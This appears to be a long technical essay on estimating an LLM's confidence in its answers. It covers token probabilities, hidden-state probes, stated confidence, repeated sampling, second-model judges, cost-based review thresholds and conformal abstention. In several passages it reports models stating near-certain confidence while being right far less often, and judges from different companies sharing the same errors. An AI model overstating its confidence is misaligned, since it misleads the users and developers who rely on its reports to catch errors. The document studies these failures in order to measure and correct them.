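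As a shortcut, the method also sets the certainty to 1 if the two most probable tokens support the same verdict, which can overstate the certainty. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.26, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.20. The shortcut sets the certainty to 1, but the totals are 0.56 for true and 0.44 for false, a difference of only 0.12.

A developer who receives only one token per position cannot calculate such totals. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for five alternatives and received one. If that token has a probability of 0.70, the remaining 0.30 could belong to one other token or to thirty tokens with 0.01 each. The entropy would be 0.61 in the first case and 1.63 in the second, and the developer could not tell which case applied.

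The same prompt may also produce different token probabilities on different runs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hardware, software versions and quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision) can all affect a model's behaviour. Providers of closed models rarely disclose these details, and their APIs don't offer fully repeatable generation. Small changes matter most near a threshold. If a customer sends answers that score below 0.90 to a reviewer, an answer that scores 0.91 on one run and 0.89 on the next is reviewed only the second time.

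### Which tasks suit token probabilities

Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 show how much the task matters. Their token score combined the probabilities from ten samples, or twenty for the cheques, so it used more information than a single reply provides.

| Task | ROC-AUC of token score | ROC-AUC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts from handwritten cheques | 0.812 | 0.500 |
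| Finding a short answer in a passage | 0.745 | 0.481 |
| Finance and law questions | 0.721 | 0.507 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.709 | 0.624 |
| Multi-part questions about regulatory filings | 0.685 | 0.620 |
| Ambiguous general questions | 0.630 | 0.623 |
| Paragraph-length financial summaries | 0.560 | 0.492 |

Token probabilities predicted correctness best in extraction, where answers are short and there are few ways to write them. For summaries, they were only slightly better than chance. The datasets had at most 200 examples, and the regulatory filings had only 30, so small differences between results are weak evidence. The gap between cheques and summaries, however, is large.

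Token probabilities suit multiple-choice answers, short labels and ratings. Katz measured the probability of each point on scales such as 1 to 5 and found that the spread tended to be wider for ambiguous items than for easy ones. That helps a developer decide which items to send to a person, although the model may still have answered an ambiguous item correctly.

Long text is much harder to score. Müller and colleagues tested a method that checks each token's likely alternatives for contradictions and then multiplies the resulting token scores. Answers averaged 286 to 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset, and the product fell close to zero for both correct and incorrect answers. Agreement on the final answer remained well calibrated, but measuring it requires a final answer short enough to compare.

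When an AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, an early mistake can also make later tokens look more certain than they should. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file, it may copy the address from that file with a probability close to 1. The probability would correctly indicate that the address matches the file, but it would not show that the agent had opened the wrong file several steps earlier.

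## Would a score read from the model's hidden states work better?

A probe usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do, as long as the answers resemble those in its training data. On new kinds of questions, it loses some or all of that advantage. For a closed-weight model, this is a practical problem because only the provider can read the hidden states, but the developer has the answers the probe should be trained on.

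### How to train a probe

Researchers give the model a large set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the hidden state at the last token of each answer. They use the last token because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one can reflect both the question and the whole answer. They then fit the weights and the constant so that the probe's score $\hat{p}$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, without changing the language model. The squeezing function is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so if the weighted sum for a new answer is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12.

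Choices made in training affect how to read the score. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch used got about three quarters of the training questions right, so they gave each right answer about a third of the weight of a wrong one. For answers that are right with probability $q$, training then minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\,q\ln \hat{p} - (1-q)\ln(1-\hat{p})$$

which is lowest at $\hat{p} = q/(3-2q)$. An answer with a 75% chance of being right therefore gets a score of 0.5. This is one reason why the probe's raw scores were too low, an error that rescaling removed.

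### From trivia questions to invented names

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers had a target probability of two thirds. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the added output, rather than only fitting a probe to its hidden states.

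The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, they reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on school mathematics problems, and they were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Adding arithmetic, code and a word-prediction task to the training data raised the ROC-AUC on school mathematics to 0.75, although the training data still contained no such problems. Documents in the prompt also affected the score. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

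*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) left the models unchanged and fitted a simple probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. It tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on trivia had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on trivia, compared with 0.76 for a classifier that saw only the text of the question. The probe's lead grew on factual topics it wasn't trained on, with 0.88 against 0.67 on which country a city is in and 0.77 against 0.57 on Olympic medals. But on school mathematics the probe scored 0.50, which is chance.

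Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented details, and in long answers these did much better than measures based on token probabilities or repeated samples. On factual questions put to Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for both token entropy and semantic entropy. A version that also adjusted the model's parameters reached 0.90. On medical answers, which were not in the training data, the linear probe again scored 0.87, while token entropy fell to 0.65.

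Even so, the best probes caught only about 70% of the invented items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. In a separate test, the software stopped the model whenever a token looked suspicious, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues judged this too unreliable for production. Their probes also aren't designed to catch a false relationship between real things, such as the right drug paired with the wrong disease.

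### How much work a probe could save

Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the consulting company Egen AI, measured how many answers a product could accept without review, which is what developers most want to know. They used Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested each score on 10,705 answers. All but 164 of these were to questions from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia passages in which each correct answer is a phrase from the passage. The model got 81% right.

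They compared the probe with scores that need less access to the model. Three text-only classifiers were trained on the same graded answers. A separate open model turned each passage, question and answer into numerical summaries, which were the classifiers' only input. In another test, Gemma graded its own answers in a second call.

| Score | ROC-AUC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 97% accuracy |
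|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifiers (best of three) | 0.80 | 75.2% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemma grading its own answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The token probabilities reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 only because Alves and Vermeersch averaged them over the answer itself. Averaging over the whole reply, which also contained formatting and an explanatory sentence, lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.64.

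For a workload of 10,000 answers, of which 8,100 are right, a 95% accuracy target gives roughly these results:

| Score | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 10,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Probe | 6,210 | 310 | 3,790 |
| Best text-only classifier | 2,270 | 110 | 7,730 |
| Token probabilities | 1,540 | 80 | 8,460 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

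With the probe, reviewers would see 3,790 answers, fewer than half as many as with token probabilities, and about 1,590 of them would be wrong. The accepted answers would contain more errors in total because there would be four times as many of them.

The probe's advantage depends heavily on the accuracy target. At 90%, the probe would accept 8,550 answers and token probabilities 7,180, a much smaller gap. ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, but meeting a strict target depends on the highest-scoring answers, and the other methods still gave high scores to too many wrong answers. A developer who sorts support tickets and can tolerate one mistake in ten would gain far less from a probe than one who fills in patient records.

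Choosing the threshold on the same answers used to measure coverage can make a score look better than it is. Alves and Vermeersch therefore repeated the test, choosing each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and applying it to the rest. The probe's coverage at the 95% target barely changed, to 61.9%, and the accepted answers still met the target. One text-only classifier missed its 97% target, reaching 94.2%.

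### What happens on new data

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the probe, without retraining it, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks. Its average ROC-AUC fell to 0.82, still higher than the 0.73 for token probabilities. But coverage at 95% accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 20.7%, so a developer with 10,000 such answers would have to review 7,930 of them. None of the other scores covered more than 0.4%.

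Even the 20.7% figure applies only if someone has graded answers from the new datasets and chosen a new threshold. If a developer had kept the old threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers would have fallen from 95% to 88%, more than doubling the share of errors. This is partly because the model answered only 65% of the new questions correctly. All six datasets still pair a question with a passage, so they are closer to SQuAD than many commercial uses are.

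The study tested only one small model, at reduced numerical precision. A stronger model might grade its own answers much better than Gemma did, which would narrow the probe's lead. The study also can't show whether the probe detects popular misconceptions, the errors that token probabilities are most likely to miss. The 164 TruthfulQA answers cover these misconceptions but are too few to rank the methods. On them, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70), and Gemma's grading of its own answers got 0.66.

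### Larger models, reasoning and code

Probes also work on reasoning models, whose final token probabilities are often uninformative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that read the hidden state at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on trivia had a calibration error between 0.01 and 0.08 on four sets of factual questions, compared with 0.18 to 0.66 for verbalised confidence. It was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 against 0.81 on one of the sets it had not been trained on. On competition mathematics, the probe's scores were still useful for ranking answers but no longer matched the actual success rate.

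*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 8 billion parameters that predicts news events. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities, and the gap widened on an unseen sports news source. Both studies compared probes with stated confidence, which performed worse than token probabilities in Alves and Vermeersch's results.

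The evidence from code is less favourable. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two larger models write programs and then asked each model whether its own program was correct. They compared a probe with the probability of the answer "Yes", which a developer could obtain from logprobs. These are the ROC-AUC values for predicting whether a program passed its tests:

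| Model | Score | Same programming language | New programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

With gpt-oss, changing the language eliminated the probe's entire lead, and changing the type of task could lower a probe's score even more. When the team trained Qwen's probe on practical programming tasks and tested it on contest problems, it scored 0.70, while the probability of "Yes" scored 0.82. Probes that predicted whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right fell to about chance on a new benchmark, for both models and whichever of the two benchmarks they were trained on. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also found no advantage for the probe on code from Qwen2.5-Coder, where the probe scored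 0.68 and log probability scored 0.70.

Campos and colleagues tried to make the probe more robust by restricting it to the part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. To find that part, they copied pieces of the hidden state from one run into another and checked whether the verdict changed. Restricting the probe raised the ROC-AUC for Qwen's verdicts in a new programming language from 0.67 to 0.73, but gave no such gain for gpt-oss.

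Probes seem to detect difficult questions more than individual mistakes. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the ROC-AUC was only about 0.65, and choosing the highest-scoring answer was hardly better than a majority vote. When the programming language changed, Campos and colleagues got an ROC-AUC of 0.58 to 0.64 for programs written for the same problem. Probes are therefore good enough for a developer who wants to send hard questions to a person, but not for picking the best of ten drafts.

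Probes also don't reliably identify questions that are beyond the model's ability. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe was worse at catching errors caused by gaps in the model's ability than at catching near misses. Developers would particularly want to catch the errors caused by those gaps.

### Could other signals replace the hidden state?

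A score read from the model's hidden states can beat every other score individually and still add little to all of them combined. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this on cybersecurity questions with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the hidden state to a predictor that used the text, token scores and repeated samples raised the ROC-AUC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice.

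The first figure is weak evidence about other tasks. The models had to name entries in a security catalogue, and the name alone predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for one of them, which left almost no room for improvement. The multiple-choice result is more informative, and suggests that much of what a probe detects is also available elsewhere. But the combined predictor needs several replies to each question, while a probe needs only one, and it also needs logprobs, which many closed models don't return.

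A strong enough text classifier may also match a probe of the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a reply, whether the final answer would be right. A probe of the hidden states reached a ROC-AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple word-count classifier, but it did not beat a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text.

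Developers could even run a closed model's answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues tested this approach among five open models, the ROC-AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with a model's own probe. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, though, perhaps because a small model can't recognise facts it doesn't know. The largest model in the test had 70 billion parameters, so the method may work less well on the strongest commercial models.

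### What a provider would have to do

Running probes on a commercial model is feasible. Google staff have added them to production versions of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Deciding whose answers a correctness probe should be trained on is harder.

A provider could train one general probe for each model on public questions with known answers. It could label code answers by running tests, but long factual text is harder to label. Obeso and colleagues had Claude check names and dates by searching the web, and its labels agreed with a person's on 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unaltered items.

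A general probe would rank answers, but developers would still have to grade some of their own answers to choose a threshold. Results on the six new datasets suggest that the ranking would be useful for question answering, since the probe still outperformed the other scores. For code, developers might do better with ordinary token probabilities, which changed less from one setting to another.

A probe trained on the developer's own graded answers should work better, but the developer would have to share those grades with the provider or use a service that lets customers train probes on hosted models. The developer would not need many grades. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as more than 48,000. Campos and colleagues used 512 right and 512 wrong programs. If a product is right 81% of the time, a developer would have to grade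 about 2,700 answers to find 512 wrong ones.

A provider could also train the model to write the probe's score as part of its answer. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and cut the calibration error of its stated confidence on unseen question sets from 0.54 to 0.11. Customers would need no new API feature, but the provider would have to retrain the model itself to change the score.

The provider would have to fit a new probe for every new model, because a probe's weights only work on the hidden states of the model it was fitted to. Smaller changes can matter too. When Xi and colleagues made the sampling more random, the best layer to read from changed in one of their two models.

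Between model releases, the need to refit depends on how much the developer's traffic changes. None of these studies tests a refitting schedule. Alves and Vermeersch recommend continuous retraining and having people regularly review some high-scoring answers, which would otherwise go unchecked. A sample of 200 accepted answers should contain about 10 errors at 95% accuracy and about 24 at 88%, so a monthly check of that size would usually reveal a drop like the one they measured.

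## Can developers estimate confidence without the provider's help?

Developers can build a usable confidence score from text output alone. For grading the quality of text, such a score may now be as good as one based on token probabilities. It compares less well when a product must accept many short answers and still meet a strict accuracy target. The confidence scores a model states are often too coarse for this, repeated sampling multiplies the cost, and a second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

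### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalised confidence takes only a few extra tokens, but for years it had a poor reputation. The 2023 G-Eval paper found that ratings clustered on a few whole numbers, and a large comparison in 2024 found that models were systematically overconfident. Hsiao recounts that the usual advice was to prefer logprobs.

Recent models still cluster their confidence ratings on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions. For each model, just three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right, so a developer who accepted only those answers would still get 21 errors in every hundred. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so a rating of 100 gave almost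 no information about correctness. The ROC-AUC of 0.79 reported for Gemini is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the study's evidence for clustering is stronger than its evidence about how well ratings rank right answers above wrong ones.

The choice of scale affected how much of the available information about correctness the ratings captured. On Dai and Wang's measure, where 1 means all of it, a 0–20 scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. A 60–100 scale lowered it to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.58 for Gemini, because the models' ratings clustered near the top.

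### What the stated number reflects

Verbalised confidence can add information to token probabilities only if it does more than restate them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether it does, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They copied the hidden state from just after a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run stayed the same. The model had apparently formed an assessment right after answering and retrieved it when the prompt asked for a rating.

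Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. But the extra information did not make stated confidence more accurate than token probabilities. On trivia questions, stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average logprob of the answer.

A model's stated confidence may partly measure how likely it is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered, stated their confidence and later chose whether to stand by the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated logprobs tracked correctness. A developer who wants to find errors needs a signal that tracks correctness, as the logprobs did.

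### Better prompts for grading text

Hsiao tested whether a better prompt could make stated confidence more useful when a model grades text. With the baseline prompt, the model answers True or False and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, guided by a description of what each range of scores means. Hsiao's revised prompt, which still takes only one call, adds a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue for True, then for False, before deciding.

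The study covered up to 18 models and three benchmarks. On AggreFact, ten models each judged whether source documents supported 2,700 claims. The full prompt reduced calibration error for all ten, including these six:

| Model | Baseline | With warning | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
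| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Hsiao's calibration plot gives slightly different figures for Sonnet 4.5, a fall from 8.9% to 3.8%. The warning produced most of the improvement, and the debate made calibration worse on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The full prompt also lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on the older models, but raised it by 0.7 on the newer ones.

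The warning is most useful to developers without graded answers, because those who have them could correct general overconfidence by fitting a curve. The warning also spread the scores over more of the range, which gives developers more places to set a threshold. Hsiao did not measure coverage at a target accuracy, so it is unclear how many more judgements a product could accept.

The comparison with logprobs used a different benchmark, SummEval, in which experts rated summaries for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. The experts agreed most about consistency and least about relevance. Automatic scores tend to match expert ratings less well on more subjective qualities, and Hsiao measured how steeply the match declined. The decline was less steep for G-Eval, the logprob-based method, than for stated confidence on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but steeper on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated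 confidence also matched the experts better with each GPT generation, while G-Eval's results fluctuated.

This comparison is a narrow basis for preferring stated confidence in general. It covers four models from one provider and three qualities of a summary. A score that matched the experts equally badly on all three would also look robust. The model wrote out arguments first under the full prompt but gave only a rating under G-Eval, so the two methods differ in more than the type of score. Hsiao also left out tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The results support using stated confidence to grade text, but they don't show that it would detect a model's own factual errors.

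### Why small and large models seem to disagree

Studies of small models are much less favourable to stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five question sets and found average calibration errors of 0.28 to 0.44. Averaging the confidence from three prompts barely helped. Training did help, with a loss that adapts the Brier score to stated numbers:

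$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model states the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected loss is lowest when the model always states the number closest to its true chance of being right. After this training, the average errors were between 0.11 and 0.29, which suggests that a provider could train away much of the overconfidence.

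Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, ran small and large models on the same questions. These are their results for stated confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 0.64 | 91% | 0.73 |
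| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 0.58 | 93% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 0.32 | 88% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62% | 0.12 | 74% | 0.83 |

For a model that is overconfident at every level, accuracy plus calibration error equals its average stated confidence. On that assumption, the first three models averaged about 90% confidence regardless of how often they were right, and only GPT-5-mini lowered its confidence to match the difficulty of the questions. A model that always states 90% can look well calibrated on an easy test but will look badly calibrated on a hard one. This also helps explain how Alves and Vermeersch's small model could have a low calibration error and almost no ability to pick out wrong answers. The models in the table differ less in ROC-AUC than in calibration, so the choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement.

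The type of question matters too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. But a quarter of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could only be answered by someone who had been there. A model can score well on those by recognising the type of question, which is easier than noticing a mistake in an answer that looks sound.

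Even the strongest models can be badly overconfident on ordinary questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers confidence scores from 90 to 100. Those scores averaged about 98%, but only 81% to 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to test small and large models from the same family on questions chosen so that each model gets about the same share right. They would record both logprobs and stated confidence for each answer, with and without Hsiao's warning, and compare ROC-AUC and coverage at 95% accuracy. If stated confidence still improved with model size, the cause would be better self-assessment rather than easier questions. Outsiders could already run this test on open models.

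### Asking the same question ten times

Agreement scoring requires only extra replies from the provider. Counting matching labels is easy, but for free text a small auxiliary model has to compare every pair of replies, and ten replies make 45 pairs.

Wang and Zhang compared such methods with stated confidence, using five samples per question. The figures are averages over four models and three sets of open-ended questions:

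| Method | Samples | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated for one answer | 1 | 0.72 |
| Probabilities stated for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Agreement between replies (11 versions) | 5 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for candidates, combined across replies | 5 | 0.83 |

Asking for several candidate answers in one reply, with probabilities that add up to 1, worked about as well for estimating confidence as comparing five separate replies. Doing both worked better still. A developer who can't afford repeated sampling should at least ask for several answers with probabilities.

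Ten separate requests cost ten times as much as one, but the multiple is lower if the provider charges for the prompt only once. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, a reply has 100, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. One call costs as much as 2,500 input tokens, and ten replies with the prompt charged once cost as much as 7,000, which is 2.8 times as much. If each reply also needs 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the totals are 7,500 and 57,000, and the multiple rises to 7.6. If a call returns logprobs, the developer gets a score with the first reply.

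For one-token labels without reasoning, sampling is also a less precise way to get the token probability. If the software draws tokens straight from the softmax probabilities, the share of replies with a given label estimates that label's probability. Ten replies will all agree 60% of the time when the probability is 0.95, and 90% of the time when it is 0.99, so perfect agreement hardly separates the two. Post-trained models often give probabilities much closer to 1, where any useful differences would take thousands of replies to detect. This could explain why token probabilities did so much better than semantic entropy on the handwritten cheques in Pawar and colleagues' test.

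Sampling is a better substitute when the model reasons first, because different replies can then reach different conclusions.

### Asking a second model

A developer can also have another company's model check each answer. This usually costs less than drawing ten samples, but it works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models share mistakes by having them choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

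To express how much evidence $n$ judges provide, the study converts them into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average error correlation $\bar{\rho}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But a majority vote of six leading and five open models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

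If one model answers questions and another checks the answers, and each is wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent. With the same dependence as above, both would be wrong 7.7 times as often, or in about 5% of cases. The checker would then miss roughly six in ten of the first model's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this problem in models that grade answers. These judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same ones, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider. They also underrated models stronger than themselves, so a cheap model is a poor judge of a leading one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models also prefer their own writing and that of related models, although some of the apparent bias can reflect real differences in quality.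 A developer who uses a second model as a judge should therefore grade a sample of answers by hand to see which errors both models share.

### Where only the provider can help

Developers need the provider's signals least when they use a model to grade summaries or other text, at least with recent GPT models, whose stated confidence can compete with logprobs if the prompt is good. For answers that follow long reasoning, developers can combine sampling with stated probabilities, and logprobs for the final answer would add little. A hidden-state probe could still be useful because, unlike sampling, it needs only one reply.

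The gap is clearest for short labels and extracted values at high volume. One call with logprobs gives a finer score than a confidence number the model states, and it costs much less than repeated sampling. Developers with thousands of graded answers can also train a classifier on the text, which worked about as well as token probabilities in Alves and Vermeersch's test. But neither method came close to the probe at strict accuracy targets, and the probe depends on the provider.

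Popular misconceptions remain hard to catch with any of these signals, internal or external, and a second model may well share them.

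## Do confidence scores make products more reliable in use?

Confidence scores can make an automated product more reliable if the developer has checked them against graded answers and chosen a threshold based on how serious an error would be. They help less consistently when a person reads them. In some experiments, a score changed how much people trusted an answer without improving their decisions, and in one, it made people agree with the model more often whether the model was right or wrong.

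### When to accept an answer without review

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, an error costs $E$ and a review costs $R$. Accepting the answer unreviewed has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$, which is lower than the cost of a review when

$$(1-p)E < R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.96, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share $d$, a review prevents less damage and the threshold falls to $1 - R/(dE)$, which is 0.95 for reviewers who catch 80% of errors.

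The rule only works if $p$ matches how often the answers are right. Suppose 1,000 answers score 0.96 but only 85% of them are right. The developer expects 40 errors costing $4,000, which is also what reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost. There are actually 150 errors, which cost $15,000, so accepting the answers costs $11,000 more than reviewing them. Scores that are too low also waste money, but less. If low scores lead the developer to review 1,000 answers of which 99% are right, the review costs $4,000 and prevents $1,000 worth of errors.

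An accuracy target for accepted answers as a group can also mislead developers. At 95% accuracy, errors cost an average of $5 per accepted answer. Reviewing an answer costs $4, so the developer would do better to review everything. At 97%, errors cost an average of $3, so each accepted answer saves $1 on average. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, a developer with a 97% target could accept 38% of answers using the probe and 8% using token probabilities. For 10,000 answers, the probe would save about $3,800 of the $40,000 cost of full review, and token probabilities would save about $800.

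### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

A developer can also send the questions with low-scoring answers to a stronger model instead of a reviewer. In this invented example, the strong model costs ten times as much per question as the cheap one. The 300 lowest-scoring answers contain 150 of the cheap model's 200 errors, and the strong model answers 210 of those 300 questions correctly.

| Method | Right answers out of 1,000 | Cost (cheap model = 1 per question) |
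|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cheap model, 300 random questions passed on | 830 | 4,000 |
| Cheap model, 300 lowest-scoring questions passed on | 860 | 4,000 |
| Strong model only | 900 | 10,000 |

Only half of the improvement over the cheap model comes from the score, and the rest comes from using the strong model at all. A fair test of a routing score therefore compares it with random routing at the same cost. The benefit also shrinks if the strong model fails on the same questions as the cheap one.

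Wang and colleagues use token probabilities to decide how much searching a fact-checking system should do. They combine the model's certainty about "true" or "false" with a check on its reasoning. The model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a second model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model is certain and its explanations agree, the system answers without searching. If it is certain but the explanations conflict, the system searches for the disputed point. If it is uncertain but the explanations agree, it first states what information it lacks. If it is uncertain and the explanations conflict, the system searches repeatedly.

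With GPT-4o, the system had an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims that required combining several facts, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to determine when to search. F1 is higher when a system finds more of the false claims and wrongly flags fewer true ones. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the system scored slightly lower than FIRE on false scientific claims, at 0.55 against 0.57. The two systems also search in different ways, so token probabilities may account for only part of the difference.

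### Refusing to answer, with a statistical guarantee

A product without reviewers can decline to answer when the score is low. In the threshold rule, $R$ then stands for the harm of leaving a customer without an answer. Conformal methods set the threshold to keep the error rate below a limit, and they don't need a calibrated score.

One version starts with $n$ graded answers. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the answers that are both accepted and wrong, $k$, and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

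$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is an error. With 500 graded answers and a 5% limit, $k$ can be at most 24. If new requests come from the same mix as the graded ones, the chance that the next answer is both accepted and wrong is then no more than 5%.

That 5% is a share of all requests, so if the product answers only half of them, up to 10% of the answers customers receive could be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the product is useful, because a product with a score that ranks answers badly can meet the limit by refusing nearly every request. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated score that separates right and wrong answers imperfectly, where cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the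 valid answers.

### Choosing among several attempts

On hard mathematics problems, a model often does better if it makes many attempts and the software takes the most common answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, used token probabilities to keep weak attempts out of the vote. Their method, DeepConf, calculates a confidence value at each position from the $k$ most probable tokens:

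$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

The confidence value is high when one token is far more likely than the rest, because the alternatives have very low probabilities. For example, it is 2.3 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.7 when both have a probability of 0.5. In one version, the software averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its lowest window average. It can drop low-scoring attempts before the vote or stop generating them partway through.

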